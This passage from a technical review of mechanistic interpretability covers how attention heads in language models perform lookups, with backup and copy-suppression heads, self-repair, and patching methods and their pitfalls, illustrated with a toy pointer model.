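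Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to identify a backup. For example, the layer 3 head above writes 0 on every input and removing it changes nothing, so it looks the same as a head that never does anything. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by the increase. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

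The method is less convincing elsewhere. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

The original circuit, found by Wang and colleagues, was incomplete by their own standard, which required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. They did so when random sets of heads were removed, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

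### Heads that write against the answer

Two other heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), attend to the correct name, as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's weights fit this account, since for 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

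A negative head therefore attends to the right cell because the lookup has already happened, but on a heat map its attention looks just like the lookup itself.

Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. The backup heads, by contrast, attend to the name more once the name movers stop predicting it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' compensation on this task to the two negative heads.

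Opposing heads are also common in other tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that help Pythia models, a family of open language models, infer a task from examples in the prompt. It counts 54 cases where a head supports the correct answer and 27 where a head works against it, across six combinations of model and task.

However, a negative contribution alone is weak evidence of suppression. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), thousands of components push down any token in any context, including tokens that were never plausible. A token that lost the competition had practically the same balance of negative and positive contributions as some other candidate. The case for head 10.7 rests on the match between where it attends and what it suppresses, together with the ablations.

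### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair against a head's direct effect, which is the amount the head's own output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding its influence through later components. Without self-repair, removing that output should lower the logit by the same amount. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output with output from an unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

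They measured this for individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found repair in the later layers of many models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct logit.

Some repair needs no other head or MLP. In Pythia, the MLP runs alongside attention, so only the final normalisation follows the heads of the last layer, and ablating those heads still cost less than expected. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. If an ablation changes this factor to S′ and the head's direct effect by ΔDE, the correct logit changes by

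Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Components often write in similar directions, so removing a head usually shortens the residual stream and makes S/S′ exceed 1. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of only 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so normalisation offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. It contributes less in the name-mover circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their ablation effects.

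Wang and colleagues suspected that repair arises from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards spare capacity. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) later weakened this explanation by finding compensation between whole layers in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one, and that nothing switches on when a component disappears. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to a full reversal (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of each later component to the verdict. It followed a nearly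 straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the signal in the intact model, and an ablation only reduces the signal it counteracts. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

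The layer 3 head in the four-cell model follows the same law. If the layer 2 head delivers λb instead of b, the layer 3 head, its backup, writes b − λb. This is zero at λ = 1, so the backup writes nothing in the intact model. A head can therefore be a dormant backup even though its response to the signal is fixed.

The claim of a single mechanism is still too strong, because changes in attention, neurons or normalisation could each make a component respond in a straight line. The main experiments also cover only one task at one token position. On the name-mover task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

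*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and copy suppression almost disappeared. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups do not simply respond to the retrieval heads' direct output.

### Erasure

Negative heads suppress a prediction, while other components more generally remove what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this could free space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are components writing to it. *The Hydra Effect* reports that late MLP layers tend to suppress the token the model currently favours. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to small sets of neurons that differ from prompt to prompt.

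Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and later neurons respond to this contribution by subtracting 0.7. A table of direct effects would show the head strongly raising the logit and the neurons strongly lowering it. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because it also removes the subtraction that the neurons perform in every normal run. The loss of that subtraction can be mistaken for self-repair of 0.7.

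If the neurons removed everything the head wrote, the head would have a large direct effect but no effect on the output. This problem is especially serious for early heads, which may write temporary information for the next few layers in a direction that happens to overlap with some token's output direction. The head's direct effect then makes it appear to promote that token, even though a later layer deletes the information before the model produces its answer. The layer that deletes it gets the opposite score, so it appears to oppose the token, also by accident.

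For a lookup, a head's direct effect measures what the head added to the sum, while its ablation effect measures what the output lost after everything downstream had reacted to the head's removal. A large gap between the two is a reason to look for erasure, backups or a change in normalisation before deciding what the head does.

### One attention feature, several heads

In the opening example, we can treat "fetch A" as a single operation that heads 1 and 2 both help carry out, rather than analyzing each head separately. Researchers call such an operation an attention feature or attention unit. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more of these operations than it has heads, by spreading each operation over several heads and using each head for several operations.

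In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described a model built on this idea, the multitoken transcoder. A transcoder is a substitute for part of a network that produces the same output from a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The multitoken version works in three steps:

1. An encoder detects features at each source position.
2. Each feature moves to later positions along its own attention map, which is a weighted combination of the original heads' maps.
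3. A decoder turns the features that arrive into a vector and adds it to the output.

The weights in the second step form the feature's head loading vector. For "fetch A" in the opening example, that vector is (2, −1), and the combined map has 1 on A and 0 on B. Negative weights also occur in practice. Jermyn and colleagues found many features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous token.

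Researchers trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. To test for superposition, they trained a second version that ties each feature to one head. The second version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce a layer's output as well as the first, and its features more often connected unrelated tokens.

That is decent evidence that single heads are the wrong unit of analysis, but it doesn't show why. A feature tied to one head would also fit poorly if several heads duplicated the same lookup. The harder-to-interpret features favour superposition over duplication, since a duplicate should be as easy to interpret as the original. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

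Features may also be spread over layers. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10. For the same error, one autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. Both layers contain clear induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so these two layers were especially likely to overlap.

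### Replacing the whole attention layer

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original attention maps, so they can't explain why heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the original layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't overcome the training problems.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a related design to work in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their replacement layer, Lorsa, has hundreds of times as many heads as the original. Each head writes along a single direction, and only the most active heads contribute at any position.

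| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", and its function is split almost equally between two of the model's original heads, 5.0 and 5.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads together fetch the 36 in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits 4 to 6, and the third to final digits 6 to 8. All three attend to the same place, and none carries the number by itself, but only 36 meets all three conditions.

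About 25% of Lorsa's units are spread over several original heads. The other three quarters seem to belong mainly to one head, so head-by-head analysis may be more useful than the idea of superposition suggests. However, Lorsa's design may exaggerate this fraction, because its heads share query and key matrices in groups of 64 or 128, and each group has nearly the same form as one original head.

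Lorsa does not reproduce the original layer exactly. Its errors tend to occur on the same tokens and in the same directions as those of sparse autoencoders trained on that layer, so both methods may be missing the same part of the computation. Most of its heads are never active. He and colleagues also failed to find Lorsa heads that compose through queries or keys, the kind of composition a pointer lookup needs.

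### Explaining the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up the question of why a head attends where it does. They set multitoken transcoders aside because errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the explanation. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Because an attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

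score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j · (f_i W_QK g_j) + terms for bias and error

Here a_i is the strength of feature f_i at the query position, b_j is the strength of feature g_j at the key position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features attract the head's attention.

A second calculation splits each connection between features among the heads. For each head, it multiplies the attention weight by how much the head's OV circuit carries from the source feature to the target feature. In the opening example, head 1 contributes +1 and head 2 contributes 0 to the connection from A. For B, they contribute +1 and −1, so listing the contributions separately shows the cancellation.

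One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that fetch the name combine a general search for names with a more specific search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from those heads' keys, the model named other aunts instead.

Kamath and colleagues had to do this in 3% to 10% of the candidate heads for a lookup of one word. When they kept the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one starts.

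The method explains scores rather than attention weights. A cell may get a high weight because its own score is high or because the competing scores are low, and the researchers still had to look by hand for inhibition that lowers the competing scores.

Most other replacement models leave out attention. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that those built from transcoders keep the original attention patterns fixed. They match the original model exactly on a given prompt only because error terms correct for whatever the transcoders miss, so an exact match does not measure how much the features explain.

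Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space where queries and keys are compared into a few interpretable parts. A head's score is high when the query and key match within one of these parts. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) returns to single heads. Its transcoder for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives each head its own encoder so that features from different heads do not mix. This makes it easier to name a head, but it may split a feature that several heads share.

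### Naming a single lookup head

In the pointer task, two kinds of bit flips test whether a head can be named as the one that does the lookup. Flipping the addressed bit should change the head's contribution to the answer by about as much as it changes the total. Flipping any other bit should leave the head's contribution roughly the same. Head 1 in the opening example passes the first test, because it alone carries A's content, but fails the second. It fetches A only in combination with head 2, so the two should be named together.

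An ablation should then confirm that the model needs the head. If the model still answers correctly, repeating the ablation with later components held at their original outputs shows whether they were compensating. If the model now fails, it is fair to call the head the one that the intact model uses, as long as one also mentions the backups. If it still answers correctly, other heads were probably already delivering the content before the ablation.

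A head's name should also fit what the head does on other inputs. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, introducing a head-visualisation tool called HeadVis, warns that a head can behave quite differently on broad data than on one dataset. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small meets this standard unusually well, because copy suppression accounts for most of its effect on ordinary text. The name movers are better described as a group with backups, and the "Aunt Sally" lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku has no single head to name.

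*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* leaves open how the heads in its pointer model combine during a lookup. It reports that the heads do not divide the addresses among themselves, but they could still share every lookup, or one head could perform it while others obscure it. Recording each head's output during the flips already used in the paper would be a good start on answering this.

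## Interventions that locate the lookup, and how they go wrong

Recording each head's output during bit flips shows what the heads write. To find out whether the model depends on that output, and where the information in it came from, experimenters have to intervene in the computation. On the pointer task, these interventions range in precision from changing an input cell to changing a single connection between two heads.

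### Editing inputs, connections and heads

Changing the input is the coarsest test. Flipping a memory bit shows whether the answer depends on that cell, and changing the address shows whether the model then answers from a different cell. Both edits produce ordinary inputs. But all accurate models respond to them in the same way, so the test can't show how a particular model finds the cell.

Blocking one attention connection shows whether a head depends on what it reads from one position, but the two ways of doing this can give different results. In the hand-built four-cell model, with memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and address 10, a layer 1 head brings the first address bit from position 5 to position 6. Setting the head's attention weight on position 5 to zero after the softmax makes the head write nothing, and the total in the answer coordinate is 0, as it is when the whole head is removed.

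If the experimenter instead masks the score before the softmax, the softmax redistributes the weight to other positions. Suppose it all goes to position 6, which holds the second address bit. The head then copies that bit, a 0, into the coordinate for the first bit. As a result, layer 2 reads the wrong cell, 00, and the total is −0.93, whereas the first kind of block leaves the model without a clear answer.

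The mask changes nothing for the addresses 00 and 11, whose two bits are equal, although the connection is just as essential there. This is the attention self-repair described earlier. Edin and colleagues counted cases only among the most important 1% of attention weights and still found self-repair in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

Removing a head's whole output shows whether the model depends on anything the head writes. Kadem and Zheng note that replacing the output with an average (mean ablation) is less likely than replacing it with zero (zero ablation) to produce activations that never occur normally.

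Replacing a head's output with zero can bias the model toward one answer. Suppose the layer 2 head wrote 1 for a stored 1 and 0 for a stored 0, and the model answered 1 whenever the total exceeded 0.5. Zero ablation would make the model answer 0 every time, so the head would look useless on inputs whose correct answer is 0. Mean ablation would put the total at 0.5, where the model has no basis for either answer.

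But a mean can also be a value that the head never writes. Each layer 1 head writes −1 or +1, so its mean over random addresses is 0. *AtP* avoids both problems by taking the replacement from a run on another prompt. The head does produce that value on some input, but the effect depends on which prompt is chosen. If the other prompt has the same first address bit, replacing the output of the head that copies this bit changes nothing.

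### Patching in two directions

Patching the residual stream at one layer and position shows whether information that differs between two runs is present there and affects the answer. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) patch individual attention heads in the same way to decide which heads of a language model should keep full attention. They start with an input the model answers correctly and make a minimal edit that changes the answer. They then replace one head's output in the original run with its output from the edited run and measure how much the logit difference between the two answers changes.

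The patch can also go the other way, from the original run into the edited one. *AtP* calls patching from the edited run into the original noising, and the reverse denoising. The two can give opposite results. Suppose the memory is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the address is 10 in the original run and 01 in the edited run, so the correct answers are 1 and 0. If either layer 1 head's output in the original run is replaced with its output from the edited run, the model reads cell 00 or cell 11 and its answer changes to 0. Noising therefore marks both heads as essential. Restoring one head's original output in the edited run also makes the model read cell 00 or cell 11, so the answer stays 0. Denoising one head at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

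When either of two heads alone can produce the correct answer, noising one changes nothing and denoising one restores the answer. Tan and colleagues treat a component as dispensable if replacing it has a negligible effect, which is unsafe where heads duplicate each other. Activation patching measures a component's total effect, not its direct effect as they say, because the replacement output passes through everything downstream.

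### The counterfactual decides what patching finds

A patch can reveal only information that differs between the two runs. In the four-cell model, with memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and address 10, two edits change the answer from 1 to 0. One flips the stored bit in cell 10, and the other flips the first address bit, making the address 00. The table shows the position at which a patch from each edited run changes the answer.

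| Where the patch goes | Edited stored bit | Edited address bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | Position 3 | Position 5 |
| Between layers 1 and 2 | Position 3 | Position 6 |
| After layer 2 | Position 6 | Position 6 |

Both edits are needed to trace the full mechanism. The first traces the value, which stays at its cell until layer 2 retrieves it. The second traces the pointer, which reaches the readout position one layer earlier without passing through the addressed cell.

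*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* says that the extra depth assembles the query in several stages. Its trace can't test this claim about the pointer, because it compares runs that have the same pointer and differ in the addressed bit. Patching between runs with different addresses would show at which layers each address bit reaches the readout position.

The same applies to the variable-binding programs of Wu and colleagues, who changed only the digit at the start of a chain. Their patches therefore follow the digit but not how the model works out which line comes next. Changing the digit is still more informative than adding random noise, as an earlier tracing method did. Noise disturbs everything a position holds, so a restored answer doesn't show which part of that information mattered.

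Prakash and colleagues used a broader contrast for their first, coarse map. In one story, the character in the question never appears, so the correct answer is "unknown". In the other, the character appears and the answer is a drink. Patching between these runs shows which positions matter at each depth, but not whether they hold a reference to the drink or the drink itself. Distinguishing the two requires runs that differ in both the reference and the content.

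### A cross-patch

A cross-patch uses two runs with different addresses and different memories. The experimenter copies the vector at the readout position from one run, the donor, into the other, the host. If the host then returns the bit stored in its own memory at the donor's address, the vector held a pointer that the model had not yet followed. If it returns the donor's bit, the vector already held the retrieved content.

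With one-bit cells, a single pair of runs can't distinguish all three possible outcomes. The output could be the host's original bit, the host's bit at the donor's address, or the donor's bit, and at least two of these must be equal. If the cells could hold more symbols, one pair would be enough, because each of the eight cells across the two runs could hold a different symbol.

With bits, three pairs can do the same job. All three use the same addresses, here 10 for the host and 01 for the donor, and only the memories change.

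- In pair 1, every host cell stores 0 and every donor cell stores 1. The output shows which run the bit came from.
- In pair 2, both memories are 0, 0, 1, 1. The output is the first bit of the source cell's address.
- In pair 3, both memories are 0, 1, 0, 1. The output is the second bit of that address.

The three outputs together identify the source cell. In the hand-built model, patching position 6 gives the following results.

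| Where the patch goes | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Source of the bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | Host's cell 10 |
| Before layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Host's cell 11 |
| Between layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Host's cell 01 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Donor's cell 01 |

The second row shows a cell that neither run addressed. Before layer 1, position 6 holds only the second address bit, so the model combines the donor's second bit with the host's first bit. The third row shows a pointer that the model has not yet followed, and the fourth shows a completed fetch.

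A memory of 64 cells needs seven such pairs, because the two runs contain 128 possible sources and 2⁷ is 128. A broken model that always outputs 0 would appear to read the host's cell 00, but repeating the test with every stored bit reversed would expose it. The source identified by the test should also predict the patched output on random memories, since a model that mixes several cells could match one of the codes by accident.

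The lookback experiments used the same design with words instead of bits. If the patched run outputs the donor's value, that is good evidence that the patched vector contains that value. It is weaker evidence that the model has finished selecting it, because a vector containing the donor's entire memory and address would produce the same output.

### Path patching

Patching a head shows that its output matters, but not which later component uses it. Path patching changes that output along only one route. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Wang and colleagues used it to find their name-mover circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to any number of paths.

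In the four-cell model, a head in layer 1 copies the first address bit. The experimenter records this head's output on the address 00, then runs the model on the address 10 and feeds the recorded output only to the layer 2 query. The answer changes from 1 to 0. Feeding it only to the keys, only to the values or only to the final output has no effect. This confirms that the first address bit acts entirely through the layer 2 query.

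However, such a precise intervention gives the later head a mixture of two runs. Its query reflects one address while the rest of the residual stream reflects another. Nothing in this model compares the two addresses, but a trained model might respond to the conflict.

### Telling routing from gathering

A routing model selects the cell through attention, while a gathering model selects it with an MLP. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the address information at the readout position after the attention layer has run.

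Suppose the memory is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the address is 10, and we change the address information to 00 at that point. The hand-built routing model still outputs 1, because it has already fetched a 1 and doesn't use the address again. The gathering model described earlier holds all four bits at the readout position, so its MLP now selects cell 00 and the output changes to 0.

Replacing the whole vector at the readout position wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both would output 0 if the replacement came from a run with the same memory and address 00. The experimenter has to change the address information without changing the memory cells' contributions. This is possible because an attention layer's output is a sum over positions. The terms from the address positions, and whatever the readout position already held, can come from the run with address 00, while the terms from the memory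 cells keep their original values.

If later layers can still read the memory, the experimenter must also hold constant what they read from it. Otherwise a routing model could use the new address for a second lookup and appear to be a gathering model.

Changing the address bits one at a time also reveals when a lookup is split between attention and an MLP. In the earlier 64-cell example, this would be the case if attention used the first three address bits and an MLP used the last three. Changing one of the first three bits after attention would then have no effect, while changing one of the last three would select another of the eight cells that attention had copied. This experiment would be useful on the pointer model in *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*.

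The two mechanisms can be equally accurate. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study models that must recall a fact from a subject and a relation, such as a person and "birthplace". The facts are in the learned embeddings, not in the input, but the question of where selection happens is the same. They prove that one layer can solve the task with or without an MLP. In both cases, each subject's embedding contains its answers for all R relations. Either an MLP extracts the answer for the given relation, or R attention heads do. Both versions need about 6R log N dimensions for N subjects.

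In their experiments, training produced the kind of MLP selector that the first construction predicts. They then froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for a new set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts without retraining, which it could not have done if it had memorised the old ones. This test replaces the stored content and keeps the selector, while the test above changes the address instead of the content.

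### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. *AtP* reports that a single 1,024-token prompt has about 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output.

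Saturated attention can make this estimate far too small, as in the earlier example of the reversed address code. Recomputing the softmax, as *AtP* does, would give the right answer in that example because everything after the softmax is linear.

*AtP* also describes a different failure, in which a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either one can hide the component. The remedy is to repeat the estimate, removing the gradient through one layer at a time. The paper highlights three components recovered this way. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation predicts, but the third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why it was missed.

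*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how the whole downstream network responds. For neurons in the MLP layers of three model families, the curvature of the network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

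One proposed correction is to add the second-order term of the network's response, which takes one more backward pass. The ratio of this term's size to that of the original estimate serves as a reliability score, and a score near or above 1 means the estimate may be unreliable. For a large change, one can split the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. The methods give these results on the saturated lookup.

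| Method | Change in the total |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.02 |
| One second-order correction | −0.19 |
| Eight corrected steps | −1.99 |
| Exact patch | −2.00 |

The reliability score here is 8, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, although a single correction recovers only a tenth of the effect. The score can be low even when the estimate is wrong. For a patch that changes one attention score by Δs, the reliability score is |Δs| · |1 − 2α| / 2, where α is the attention weight before the patch. If α is 0.5, the reliability score is 0 however large the change. Lowering the attention score by 16 would then reduce the weight by 0.5, but the gradient estimate is a reduction of 4.

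Zhang and Wang report that five corrected steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They recommend screening all components with the low-compute estimate, then correcting only those with high reliability scores. *AtP* recommends testing the top candidates with exact patches, which is safer when the list is short. It also suggests patching random groups of the remaining components to put an upper bound on any effect the screening missed.

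*RelP* (2025) uses about as much compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradients with propagation rules from another method of explaining predictions, and it measures how well the results correlate with exact patching. Edin and colleagues also change the gradients. One of their rules corrects double counting when a change affects both the query and the key. For example, if the query is 4x and the key is 5x, their product is 180 when x is 3. Setting x to zero reduces the product by 180, but the gradient estimate of that reduction is 360, so the rule halves the estimate.

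The halving rule is wrong for a pointer lookup, where the address at the readout position affects only the query and a cell's code affects only the key. Neither effect is counted twice, so halving turns a correct estimate into an underestimate. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse when a component contributes unequally to the query and the key.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends the cross-patch into a test of a whole proposed algorithm. For the pointer task, the algorithm could have two variables, a pointer P and a fetched value V. The experimenter assigns each variable to part of the network, such as P to the two address coordinates at position 6 after layer 1. The experimenter then replaces P in the algorithm with its value from another input, and replaces the assigned activations in the network with those from the same input. Both should give the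 same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs match.

When the cells hold bits, this accuracy can be misleadingly high. In the four-cell task, a patch that does nothing agrees with the prediction in 62.5% of random pairs, because the two addresses are the same in a quarter of the pairs and the two bits match in half of the rest. Using only pairs whose predicted output differs from the original is better, because such a patch then scores 0.

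The assigned part can be a set of directions in activation space instead of individual neurons or coordinates. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of that space so that patching a few of the rotated coordinates has the predicted effect. Researchers have also tried maps more flexible than rotations, since networks may not store every variable linearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. The pointer task gives some intuition for why. If every input leaves a different vector at the readout position, a powerful enough map can decode the whole input from that vector, look up the answer itself, and return a vector that makes the network output the answer. The patch then succeeds because the map has done the lookup.

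In their experiments, such maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name-mover task in language models with random weights. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the map's complexity may still be somewhat informative.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the framework. It accepts that some of these matches seem too contrived to count as implementing an algorithm, but argues that for one precisely defined behaviour of one system, it is hard to see what an explanation could provide beyond this kind of control. That position is reasonable if the aim is to control the network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network or the map performs the lookup. A practical check is to fit the map on some addresses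 and test it on others, because a map that has only memorised the right outputs should fail on the new ones.

### Directions that work only when patched

Even a successful patch along a single direction can mislead, because that direction may combine two others that the model does not normally connect. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024.

The four-cell model reproduces it if the vector at position 6 has two extra coordinates after layer 1. One, the spare coordinate, holds a second copy of the first address bit, and no later component reads this copy. The other, the dormant coordinate, is always 0, but if it were not, the layer 2 query would add twice its value to the first address bit. An experimenter patches along the direction halfway between these two coordinates, from a run with address 00 into a run with address 10.

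| Run | Real address bit | Spare | Dormant | Bit in the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address 10 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Address 00 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Address 10, patched along the direction | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Address 10, both extra coordinates replaced | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Patching along the direction makes the model read cell 00, just as changing the address would. But the patch leaves the real address coordinate unchanged, and neither extra coordinate has any effect in a normal run. The patch works because the difference in the spare coordinate activates the dormant one. Replacing both extra coordinates completely has no effect, so it is a warning sign when patching one direction works better than patching a larger space that contains it.

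Wu and co-authors, a different group from the one that studied variable binding, argued in a reply to Makelov and colleagues that a faithful representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore (summarised in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Using such a direction therefore doesn't make a patch invalid. This is correct, so checking for ignored directions can't determine whether a patch is valid.

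Sutter and colleagues object instead to patches that connect two causally unrelated directions, whether or not the model uses both. They call the result a parasite feature. In one experiment, they searched Pythia-1B for a feature that makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. No competent model follows this rule, but the search found a feature that strongly steered the verbs. The search used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation.

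A more realistic case is two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier work had proposed a feature for carrying the one. For 27 + 64, a patch that removes the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Patching a feature found with the same kind of map had this effect. But removing the feature's two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%.

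The ablation is not conclusive, since the drop is only slightly larger than the variation among the random pairs and later components may compensate, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Their more convincing result is that the search could also connect the carry information to changes in the sum other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would need. If a search can find features for algorithms that the model almost certainly doesn't use, finding features for a plausible algorithm is weak evidence that the model uses it.

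Their paper also discusses work by Grant and colleagues on divergent representations, directions that are inactive in normal runs but become active under an intervention. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless cases from pernicious ones. A parasite feature can be harder to spot than either, because the patched vector may lie in a region that the model reaches on other inputs.

The pointer task allows a direct check because every combination of memory and address is a valid input. After patching the donor's address into the host, an experimenter can run the model on the host's memory with the donor's address and compare the activations. In the illusion above, the two runs give the same answer, but the patched run has −1 in the dormant coordinate and the wrong sign in the real address coordinate. For natural language, a matching input may not exist.

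### What circuit benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for circuit-finding methods mostly measure faithfulness, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes as whether the selected part of a network recovers the full model's behaviour on a task. The main benchmark, *MIB* (2025), compares methods on several tasks and language models. It uses replacement values from counterfactual inputs, averages or optimised constants.

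Edin and colleagues report results on *MIB* for methods that rank the connections between components. The scores below summarise how much of the full model's performance the selected connections recover across circuits of different sizes. The average covers 11 model-task combinations, and the other columns show the name-mover task in GPT-2 and multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

| Method | Average | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
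|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged along a path | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Edin and colleagues' modified gradients | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching of each connection | – | 2.30 | 0.85 |

A score above 1 means the selected circuits outperform the full model, which they can do by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. A high score therefore shows that a method separates helpful connections from harmful ones, but a circuit that omits the harmful ones does not fully explain what the model does. On a second measure, which rewards matching the full model instead of beating it, Edin and colleagues' method scored about the same as path-averaged attribution patching.

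Exact patching does best on GPT-2 but no better than ordinary attribution patching on Qwen's multiple-choice questions. It correctly measures the effect of each connection on its own, but the circuit depends on how connections work together. In a distributed lookup, the heads that score highest individually may therefore not form the best group.

Results also depend on which output the experimenter measures. Before searching for circuits, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* checked that its logit difference tracked the behaviour it was meant to explain. In the pointer task, a patch that lowers the total from 0.93 to 0.05 would show up in the logit difference but not in a count of changed answers.

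### An order of work

For a pointer model whose attention maps are hard to read, the following order puts the cheap and general tests first.

1. Compare the attention maps for several addresses on the same memory. Look for positions whose weight or rank changes with the address, and use them to propose where the address arrives, which heads fetch the bit and in which layers.
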